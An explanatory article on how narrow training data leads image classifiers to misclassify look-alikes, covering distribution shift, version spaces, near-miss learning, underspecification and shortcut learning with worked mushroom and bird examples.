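# Narrow training data and look-alike errors in image recognition

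## Classifiers, training sets and distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to a category, such as a dog breed or a tomato leaf disease. Programmers collect labelled images and run a procedure that fits a rule for each category to them, instead of writing the rules by hand. If the collection lacks pictures of things that resemble the target (the category the builders want the program to recognise), the fitted rule may accept those look-alikes too. A classifier built from pictures of dogs and cats has no category for a fox, and will quite possibly label one "dog". Computer vision researchers study such errors under several names, most of which refer to a mismatch between the images in the training set and the images the classifier is given in use.

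### From pixels to a category

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. MIT's *Introduction to Learning*, a textbook chapter, writes the input as an array of H × W × 3 values, where H and W are the image's height and width. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard teaching collection, measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it contains 3,072 numbers. The classifier outputs a probability for each category, and these probabilities add up to 1.

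Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) show how a classifier calculates scores for a toy image of four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three categories: cat, dog and ship. Each category has its own constant and its own weight for each pixel. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75. The softmax formula, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), then turns the scores z into probabilities, so that the highest score gets the highest probability. A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and may have millions of weights. Its last step is usually also softmax.

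Training sets the weights. For each labelled image the procedure computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct category. In MIT's example a classifier gives about 40% to the right answer, a guitarfish, for a loss of −log 0.4, or roughly 0.92; full confidence in the right answer would cost nothing. The procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over all N examples:

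minimise over f: (1/N) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f is the classifier, x_i an image, y_i its label and L the loss. No term in this expression specifies which features define a dog. A classifier that relies on the animal's muzzle and one that relies on the lawn behind it therefore have equal losses if they return the same probabilities for all N images.

A fitted classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, with one or more for each category. The borders between regions are called decision boundaries. Slides from the University of Pittsburgh illustrate one with a line between "zebra" and "non-zebra". Labelled examples constrain the boundary only in the parts of the space they cover. Elsewhere, the fitted weights still determine where it runs, but no examples constrain it. Every image falls in some region, so a classifier that splits probability between only "cat" and "dog"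 will label a picture of a fox or a chair as one of the two.

### What a held-out test measures

Builders normally check a classifier on a test set, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* describes as a random selection of examples withheld from training. *TinyCNN* (2026), a paper on a small plant-disease network, uses a typical split of 54,305 images from PlantVillage, a public collection of leaf photographs in 38 classes. It assigns 38,013 images to training, 8,146 to tuning and 8,146 to the final test.

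A split like this catches a classifier that has memorised its training pictures, but not a wrong rule that holds throughout the collection. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with drawings of stars and moons. Stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The images could therefore be sorted correctly by shape, by number of white pixels or by position, and all three rules would also pass a test on further images made the same way. The researchers' simple network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around.

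The same gap appears with real photographs in the PlantVillage dataset. Its makers, Mohanty and colleagues, laid plucked leaves on black or grey sheets, as *A Survey of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* recounts, and reached 99.35% accuracy on the fifth of the images they had held out. On field photographs their best model managed 31%, according to *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping*. Later systems do better, but the gap remains. *GreenAid*, a paper on another leaf-disease system, cites an ensemble of networks that scored 99.69% on PlantVillage, 83% on a collection called FieldPlant and 60% on PlantDoc, whose pictures have cluttered backgrounds and uneven light. Background, lighting and framing all differ between these collections, so the figures show that a gap exists but not which difference causes it.

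Part of the high score may also be an artefact of how the images were split into training and test sets. PlantVillage contains several pictures of the same leaves, and *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) warns that a random split can put near-duplicates in both sets.

### Distribution shift

The held-out test relies on the assumption that training distribution = test distribution, as Beery (2024) writes it in the MIT lecture *Out-of-distribution generalization*. Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting image x together with label y. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the absence of shift as P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y). Distribution shift is any departure from that equality. It occurs to some degree in nearly every practical application, according to MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Class Imbalance, Outliers, and Distribution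 Shift*.

The joint probability factors as P(x) P(y | x) and as P(y) P(x | y), where the bar means "given". The common kinds of shift are defined in terms of these factors.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the correct label for any given image, stays the same. For example, a wildlife camera's pictures of deer at noon and at midnight have the same label but very different pixels. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found six cameras with performance drops above 10% and traced all of them to a severe mismatch between training and test images. It gives the example of a camera with mostly daytime training images and mostly night-time test images.

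Under label shift, the frequency of each category, P(y), changes while its appearance, P(x | y), stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained on 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. People's actual photographs are much less evenly distributed, with many dogs and very few accordions.

The shift is more drastic when a new category appears, meaning that for some category c, P_train(y = c) is zero and P_test(y = c) is not. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a fox shown to a dog-and-cat classifier. Terminology is unsettled. Their survey calls this semantic shift, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an added class as a case of label shift. MIT CSAIL uses "concept shift" for a different problem, a change in the correct label for the same image.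 Specialists also separate new categories that resemble the known ones, as foxes resemble dogs, from those that do not, such as teapots. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) notes that the resembling kind is generally harder to detect.

If foxes were rare in the training set rather than absent, a builder could give each fox picture more weight. The standard correction for covariate shift multiplies an example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, that ratio becomes infinite where the training probability is zero. Reweighting the dog and cat pictures therefore cannot make up for the missing foxes.

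Which heading a look-alike falls under also depends on the list of labels. If the classifier chooses between "dog" and "not dog", the fox has a correct label that existed in training, but the range of images under that label has changed. By the definitions above, the same fox is then a case of covariate shift. The practical problem is the same with either list of labels, because the training set had no labelled foxes to constrain the boundary.

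### Three ways a training set can be too narrow

In the simplest case, the training set contains no look-alikes. It might have dogs and cats, or dogs and a negative set (images labelled as not the target) of furniture and cars, but no foxes, wolves or coyotes. A classifier can tell dogs from furniture and cars by pointed ears and fur alone.

A training set can also be too narrow when it contains both the target and its look-alike, if an irrelevant cue always separates them. If every dog stands on grass and every wolf on snow, a classifier can tell them apart by the ground alone. Such a cue is called a shortcut. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by dividing what an image shows into core features, which define the label, and attributes such as the background, which do not. A spurious correlation exists when knowing the label makes an attribute far more probable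 in the training data, P(a | y, x_core) ≫ P(a | x_core), but not in the test data. In real collections, the cue seldom separates the classes perfectly. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of water birds and land birds against water and land backgrounds, the smallest group is water birds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training images (1.2%). These images contradict the background rule, but a classifier can ignore them with little effect on its average loss.

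The central problem in both situations is that the training data has few or no contrasting cases, which are labelled examples on which the intended rule and a wrong rule give different answers. A fox labelled "not dog" and a dog on snow are both contrasting cases.

The remaining possibility is that the training set includes all the relevant pictures but its labels are too coarse. For example, dogs and foxes may both be labelled "animal", or two species of albatross "seabird". *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) observes that even labels like "cat" and "dog" hide differences of breed, size and colour. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist add finer labels to the test images of a hip-fracture detector. The detector found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but 90.0% of the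 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the cervical group, differences that the overall score did not reveal. These subgroups lie inside the target category, so the errors are missed fractures. When a coarse label covers both a target and its look-alike, the training signal contains nothing that distinguishes them, however many pictures there are.

Coarse labels matter most for models trained on captions from the web. A vision-language model learns from images and text together, so its "labels" are whatever people wrote beside their pictures. Someone who photographs a tern may well write "seagull" or "day at the beach". Researchers can relabel a small curated dataset, but relabeling billions of captions is hardly practical.

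### Counting the errors

Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, is a poor measure of look-alike errors. MIT CSAIL gives the standard warning: if 0.2% of card transactions are fraudulent, a program that always returns "not fraud" is 99.8% accurate. Better measures count false positives and false negatives separately. The table gives invented counts for a dog detector shown 1,000 animals.

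| Animal in the image | Detector returns "dog" | Detector returns "not dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fox | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other | 10 | 840 | 850 |
| All | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an image of something else that the detector accepts as the target. There are 50 here, and 40 of them are foxes. A false negative is an image of the target that the detector rejects, and here these are the 10 missed dogs. Precision is the share of accepted images that show the target, which is 90/140 or 64%. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of target images that the detector accepts, which is 90/100 or 90%. The F-score combines precision and recall, and is 0.75 here if both are weighted equally.

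Removing the fox row gives the results for a test set without foxes. Recall stays at 90%, but precision rises to 90% and accuracy from 94% to 98%, although the detector is unchanged.

Precision also depends on how common the target is. If there were 10 dogs instead of 100 and nothing else changed, the detector would accept 9 dogs and 50 other animals. Its precision would fall to 15%, while its accuracy would stay at about 94%. Label shift alone can lower precision, so a drop in precision does not prove that a classifier has become worse at telling two things apart.

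Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' results on collapsed lungs show how to check whether lower precision is only an effect of rarity. Their X-ray classifier had a precision of 0.90 on cases with a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, and 0.60 on cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the rarity of untreated cases could explain some of the difference. But they also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. This measure does not depend on how common positives are, and it was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without, so the classifier was worse on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

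A test set that contains only positive examples cannot reveal false positives. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* tested its leaf classifier on images from another source, but every leaf in that set was diseased. The test therefore measured recall on unfamiliar images but not the false-positive rate, as the paper acknowledges. A program that labelled every image "diseased" would have had perfect recall on that set.

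## Why examples without contrasts leave a category undefined

A training set without look-alikes does not determine which category the builder means. This defect is more basic than the lack of look-alikes in a test set, which hides a classifier's errors. It arises before anyone chooses a network or a training procedure, and a person learning from a basket of mushrooms would face the same problem, even with a perfect memory.

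### Rules that fit the same mushrooms

Suppose a builder wants a classifier for edible mushrooms and has photographs of two species. The positives are white button mushrooms, the kind supermarkets sell. The negatives are fly agarics, the poisonous red toadstools with white spots. A button mushroom has a white cap, brownish-pink gills and a plain stem base. A fly agaric has a red cap, white gills and the remains of a cup-like sheath around its base, which count as a cup here. At least three rules sort every photograph correctly:

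- a mushroom is edible if its cap is white
- a mushroom is edible if its gills are brownish-pink
- a mushroom is edible if it has no cup at the base

The destroying angel is a deadly species with a white cap, white gills and a cup. One photograph of it, labelled "not edible", eliminates the cap rule, which would have classified it as edible. The gill rule and the cup rule both classify it as not edible, so both remain possible, and a thousand more photographs of the species would not distinguish between them.

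Rules can also combine features. A rule may require any one, any two, or all three, which makes seven rules. All seven fit the original photographs, and the destroying angel eliminates one. If the builder allows any rule at all, 64 fit the original photographs. Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, and the two original species fix the labels of two, so the other six are free and 2⁶ = 64. The destroying angel fixes one more label, which leaves 32 rules.

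The UT Austin lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)* give a similar example with coloured shapes. A small red circle and a large red circle are positive, while a small red triangle and a large blue circle are negative. The rule "red and circular" fits all four examples. So does "small and circular, or large and red", but the two rules classify a small blue circle differently. Most people would choose the simpler rule, though both fit the examples equally well. The slides call any criterion for choosing among rules, other than fit to the data, a "bias". Neural networks also have biases, which may or may not favour the rule the builder had in mind.

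### Near misses

Patrick Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), describes an early program that depended on well-chosen negative examples. The program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. It first turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) goes through the program's lesson on arches, which took four scenes.

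The teacher begins with an arch, two upright blocks with a brick across the top, and the program stores its description. The next scene is identical except that the uprights touch, and the teacher labels it "not an arch". The program compares the two descriptions, finds that contact between the uprights is the difference, and marks it as forbidden. In another non-arch, the uprights do not support the top block, so the program marks support as required. Finally, the teacher presents a true arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The smallest stored class that includes both shapes is "prism", so the program loosens the description to allow any prism on top. The final description is a prism resting on two uprights that do not touch.

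Winston called the two negatives near misses because each differed from the concept in only one respect. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains that if a negative differs in several features, any of them might be the reason it fails to qualify, and the program cannot tell which to forbid or require. Positive examples can differ in several features at once. An arch with a different top and a different colour is still an arch, so the program can safely loosen both conditions. In *Lecture 15* of an MIT course, Winston gave the rule that near misses always narrow a description and positive examples always widen it.

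By this standard, the fool's funnel is a near miss for the button mushroom. It is a poisonous species with a white cap and no cup, and it differs from the button mushroom only in its gills, which are pale. Labelling it "not edible" eliminates the rule that a mushroom without a cup is edible. The destroying angel is not a near miss, because it differs in both gills and cup.

A near miss can also turn an incidental property into a requirement. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, the instructor imagines the program receiving one blue lamp after another. However many blue lamps it receives, its description of a lamp allows blue but does not require it. If the teacher then presents an otherwise identical red lamp as a near miss, the program may make blue a requirement.

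The method requires a teacher who knows the program's current description and can build an object one step away from it. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could put the program "irreparably off the track". They also note that the program had to give support and contact priority over colour and other details when comparing scenes. The method is harder to apply to photographs, because two pictures of different mushrooms differ in thousands of pixel values. Whether they differ in "one respect" depends on an existing list of features, and an image classifier starts without one.

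### The rules still standing

Tom Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977) presented an algorithm that finds all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, instead of revising a single description. He developed the idea in a 1982 article, *Generalization as Search*. The version space is the set of rules that no example has yet contradicted. The table tracks the seven mushroom rules as a builder adds one species at a time.

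| Species added | White cap | Brownish-pink gills | No cup | Edible | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White button | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Fly agaric | no | no | no | no | 7 |
| Destroying angel | yes | no | no | no | 6 |
| Fool's funnel | yes | no | yes | no | 4 |
| Chestnut mushroom | no | yes | yes | yes | 2 |
| Yellow stainer | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |

The fly agaric eliminates none of the seven rules, because it differs from the button mushroom in every listed feature and they all exclude it. It is the easiest negative to tell apart from the target and the least informative. The four rules that remain after the fool's funnel all require brownish-pink gills, but they differ in whether they also require a white cap or a plain base. The chestnut mushroom, a brown-capped variety of the button mushroom, then eliminates the two rules that require a white cap. It is a positive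 example, so contrasting cases need not be negatives.

A program does not have to store every rule that fits the examples. Porter describes how LEX, a program by Mitchell and colleagues that learned heuristics for integration in calculus, stored only the most specific and the most general of the surviving rules. Every rule between those two boundaries also fits the examples. If all surviving rules agree on a new mushroom, its label follows from the data. If they disagree, the data do not settle the label, and a program that had kept the version space could report this. An ordinary image classifier keeps one fitted rule and returns a label whether or not the surviving rules agree.

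The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. The yellow stainer is a poisonous relative of the button mushroom that matches it on all three features, so no rule built from those features can separate them. A forager could identify the yellow stainer by cutting the base of its stem, where the flesh turns bright yellow, but that feature is not among the three. Porter's survey assumes that the features are adequate and the labels are free of errors. The second assumption matters as much as the first because a single wrong label can eliminate the correct rule.

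### The region where two rules disagree

The argument also applies beyond mushrooms and lists of features. Let f be the intended rule, g a wrong rule, and D the set of images on which they give different answers. For the gill rule and the cap rule, D includes destroying angels, fool's funnels and chestnut mushrooms.

Suppose the source of the training images never produces an image from D, so that P_train(D) = 0. Then f and g give the same answer on every training image and on every held-out test image from the same source. More training or test images from that source therefore cannot distinguish the two rules.

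In use, images from D may turn up. If f is always correct, g is wrong on D and nowhere else:

error of g in use = P_use(D)

If 4% of the mushrooms that people photograph in a wood belong to D, a classifier that has learned g will be wrong 4% of the time, even if it made no errors in testing. If people photograph only supermarket mushrooms and fly agarics, it will never be wrong. The error rate depends on where people use the classifier, and the training data contains no information about that.

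The intended rule, f, may also make mistakes. With two possible labels, exactly one of the rules is right on each image in D. If f is wrong on a share q of these images, g's error exceeds f's by P_use(D) × (1 − 2q), which is at most P_use(D).

Few real sources exclude D completely. Say that a fraction e of training images fall in it. The chance that n independent images all miss D is (1 − e)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives

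n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

A builder needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one contrasting case if such cases make up one in 1,000 images, and about 300,000 if they make up one in 100,000. The images have to be independent, so thirty frames of one fox walking past a wildlife camera count for little more than one. The same arithmetic applies to test sets. The held-out PlantVillage set of 8,146 leaf pictures is large by ordinary standards, but if a contrasting case made up one in 10,000 images in its source, the set would have a 44% chance of containing none.

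One case is also the bare minimum. With e at 0.1%, a collection of 3,000 images will contain about three such cases, and a classifier that gets all three wrong loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, which few builders would notice. Someone who knows what D looks like can avoid this calculation by photographing a destroying angel or asking a person to label one doubtful image, but it is hard to know which rules are competing.

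### Snow, and a story about tanks

The best-known example with animals comes from a deliberately biased experiment. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through an early layer of Google's Inception network and trained a simple classifier on the output. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

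To test whether people would notice the fault, the researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky on snow, the contrasting cases for the snow rule. Even so, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and only 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue.

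The students then saw the same ten images with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduces. LIME divides a picture into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these results and displays the patches with the largest weights. This time, 3 students trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow. The sample was small, as the paper notes, and no comparison group looked at the images a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look alone.

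Ribeiro and colleagues state that they trained the bad classifier on purpose. Their result shows that a rule based on snow can fit a small training set and that trained people can overlook it. It does not show how often such rules arise by accident, although people have retold it as if it did.

An older story describes the same kind of error. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of woodland. The network classifies every held-out picture correctly, then fails completely on a new batch. Eventually someone notices that the pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the pictures without them on a sunny one, so the network has learned to tell cloudy weather from sunny weather instead of detecting tanks.

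Nobody has found a source for the tank story. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which disagree about the decade, the army, the number of photographs and whether the tanks were photographed in sunny or cloudy weather. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published an influential version in 1992. Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks* that they called it a legend and did not try to source it.

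In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He remembered suggesting afterwards that the network had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

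The essay conjectures that Fredkin was commenting on Kanal's project and that people later repeated his suggestion as fact. That is plausible but unproven. If so, the project was unlikely to have made the error, because its image processing removed absolute brightness. The story is best treated as a thought experiment, and it is a sound one. None of its photographs showed a tank in the sun, so a rule based on tanks and a rule based on weather fitted them equally well.

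### Equal scores, different behaviour

A more systematic test is to train the same model many times and see whether the copies differ on cases the training data doesn't cover. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for several kinds of system in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Together, these models are the practical counterpart of a version space, although nobody can list them all.

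For example, infections early in an epidemic grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the average duration of infection. Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate, but not the two rates that determine it. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting ten days produces the same early curve as a rate of 1.2 per day with infections lasting one day, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the standard model, though, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second.

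The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested the copies on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection showing familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

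| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Severe loss of contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Copies with nearly equal scores on ImageNet differed more on the pixelated images, and their ImageNet scores did little to predict how they ranked there. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images and about 25% of ImageNet images from the same categories.

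Pixelation lowered every copy's score by more than 50 points, and the differences between copies were small by comparison, so the choice of seed explains only a small part of the drop. Some extra disagreement on ObjectNet is also expected, since models that are often wrong can be wrong in many different ways. None of these tests involved look-alikes, but they do show that the ordinary test score does not fully determine a network's behaviour.

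The same team also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probability estimates on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the new one, which a hospital choosing between them by test score would not have seen.

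D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves the test score. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, which may draw on information missing from the picture, so a model that uses them can beat one that looks only at the lesion. Training then favours the shortcut. With underspecification, the intended rule and the wrong one score equally well, and incidental choices such as the random seed can determine which one the model learns. The paper attributes this to a lack of "positivity", the statistical requirement that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. For two competing rules, the probability of drawing a training image on which they disagree, P_train(D), must be above zero.

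If the training images fit two rules equally well, the builder only needs to add enough contrasting cases to distinguish them. But if relying on the ink marks improves accuracy on the training data, the builder has to change the data's overall balance or remove the marks.

Retraining with new seeds can reveal a tie but not rule one out. The researchers describe their method as conservative, because a few dozen copies sample only some of the models that would fit the training data. If something in the network or the training procedure favours snow over the shape of a muzzle, all 50 copies may learn the snow rule. They would then give the same answer for every image, including the huskies they get wrong.

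## Which of the fitting rules a neural network learns

When several rules fit a training set, neural networks tend to learn the one whose cue is simplest, strongest or easiest to extract from the pixels. That cue is often a shortcut, such as the ground an animal stands on, so researchers call this tendency shortcut learning. Much of it follows from gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which changes each weight in proportion to how much the change reduces the loss. The weights on a cue that reduces the loss quickly therefore grow quickly, whether or not the cue helps define the category.

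### A calculation with two cues

Suppose each picture of a bird boils down to two numbers. The label y is +1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird. The background, which is the shortcut, has the value 3y, and the bird's shape, the true cue, has the value y. Each cue determines the label perfectly, but the background is three times as strong, perhaps because it fills most of the picture. The classifier computes a score

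s = w₁ × background + w₂ × shape

and returns "water bird" if the score is positive. With two categories, the usual loss on one image becomes log(1 + e^(−ys)).

Both weights start at zero. The first gradient step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y × cue, which is 3 for the background and 1 for the shape, since y² = 1. The weights are then in the ratio 3:1, and the classifier gets every training image right. For a water bird on land, or a land bird on water, the background value is −3y, so the score is proportional to 3 × (−3y) + 1 × y = −8y, which has the wrong sign.

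Now let a share p of the training images have reversed backgrounds. The average of y × background falls to 3(1 − p) − 3p = 3(1 − 2p), while the average for shape stays at 1. A reversed image's score becomes proportional to

−9(1 − 2p)y + y = (18p − 8)y

and has the right sign only if p exceeds 4/9. After one step, therefore, the classifier fails on the exceptions unless they make up nearly half of the training set.

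Further steps can correct this. An image's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability that the classifier gives to its correct label, so images that the classifier already labels correctly with high confidence have little effect. With p = 5% and a step size of 1, the weights after the first step are 1.35 for the background and 0.5 for the shape. Ordinary images now get about 99% for the correct label, so the influence of each falls from 0.5 to 0.01, while that of each reversed image rises to 0.97. Although the reversed images are outnumbered 19 to 1, their combined influence is now almost five times as large. The background's weight shrinks, the shape's weight grows, and at the 23rd step the network classifies the reversed images correctly as well.

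If there are no reversed images, every step has the same 3:1 direction, so the ratio never changes. The gradient also shrinks, because after one step the classifier gives 99.3% probability to every correct label, and using shape better could reduce the loss only slightly. Researchers call this gradient starvation. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) summarises a theorem about linear classifiers that predicts the long-run outcome. On data that a linear rule can separate, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. In the two-cue example, that classifier puts no weight on the background if the training set has any reversed images, and keeps the 3:1 ratio if it has none.

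A few contrasting cases help here because the classifier has only two weights, so it can fit a reversed image only by relying more on shape. A network with millions of weights can also fit that image by using a detail found only in it, such as the angle of a branch, and keep using the background for every other image.

### Simple cues

A cue's simplicity, like its strength, speeds up learning. Shah and colleagues studied simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, which other researchers had credited with making networks work well on new data. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The boundary needs one piece if all positives lie above zero and all negatives below, and four if positives and negatives alternate in five bands. They give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour needs one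 piece and fails only on polar bears, whereas shape is nearly always right but much harder to compute.

Their best-known experiment joined two pictures into one. In one class, a handwritten 0 sat above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 sat above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The researchers trained four standard networks on 50,000 such images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs at random between test images did not change the accuracy. When the researchers swapped the digits instead, accuracy fell to chance. One of the networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

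The researchers built artificial data in which a simple one-cut cue was right 95% of the time and many complex seven-band cues were always right. Small networks trained on this data scored about 95% and ignored the seven-band cues entirely. Without the one-cut cue, the same networks reached 100% with the same amount of data. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed examples, led the networks to use the complex cues.

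These designs are extreme, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as strong in ordinary photographs. The result for joined pictures may also not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports finding networks that do respond to the vehicles in the same task, using a method that treats a network's largest spectral components as its most important features. However, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found a similar preference in texture recognition, where networks used a few low-frequency components (gradual changes of brightness across an image) even though the fine detail predicted the label better.

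"Simple" also has several meanings, which are not equivalent. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists low frequency, few linear regions and early learning among them. A builder therefore cannot tell which cue is simplest for a network just by looking at a collection of photographs.

### Cues that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Earlier work had often mixed the two. The researchers generated data with two cues, set the predictivity and availability of each, and compared every trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. They counted a network's reliance on the more available cue as shortcut bias only to the extent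 that it exceeded that classifier's reliance.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. They could do so even when it was less reliable, favouring a cue with 85% predictivity over one with 90% when the weaker predictor's signal was 64 times as large. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had little of it. The linear classifier in the two-cue calculation began by overusing the strong cue, but that was an early stage of training. Hermann and colleagues' data contained plenty of examples on which the cues disagreed, and a linear classifier trained to the end on such data gives a magnified cue a smaller weight, which a non-linear network is not guaranteed to do.

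The team then drew the cues as a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, a standard network, relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than animals, which may partly explain why they are such common shortcuts.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard test for background shortcuts in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in a species collection and pasted them onto pictures of other places. In the training set, they put 95% of water birds, such as gulls, albatrosses and mallards, on oceans and lakes and the rest on forest, and they reversed the proportions for land birds. In the test set, they split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds.

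The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on other photographs and trained it further in the usual way, by minimising the average loss. They did the same for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond or dark hair as the label. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour.

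| Ordinary training | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 1 pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Waterbirds, 300 passes | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| CelebA, 1 pass | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% |
| CelebA, 50 passes | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% |

The Waterbirds rows partly resemble the two-cue calculation. After one pass, the network gets nearly all of the worst group wrong, and with longer training it fits every exception in the training set. It still fails on 40% of new images from the worst group, so it must have fitted many of the exceptions through details that do not carry over. If it had fitted them by learning the shape of water birds, its test score should have risen almost as far as its training score.

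The average accuracy of 97.3% hides this because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. Water birds on land are so rare in that set that a 40% error rate on them lowers the average by only about half a percentage point.

A follow-up paper, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), examined why large models memorise exceptions. The researchers gave rare groups extra weight in the loss and varied the model size. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error rate of 26.6% on the worst group, while models large enough to fit every training image had error rates of at least 42.4%. On CelebA, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to over 60% for the large ones. Average error fell as the models grew.

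The researchers think this happens because large models tend towards solutions that require less memorising. A classifier that uses the background has to memorise the roughly 240 Waterbirds images where the background is wrong. If shape were hard to read in a tenth of the images, a classifier that uses shape would have to memorise about 480. In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only if the exceptions were rare enough and the shortcut was clear enough compared with the true cue. With equal numbers of matched and reversed examples, larger models did better on every measure the researchers report.

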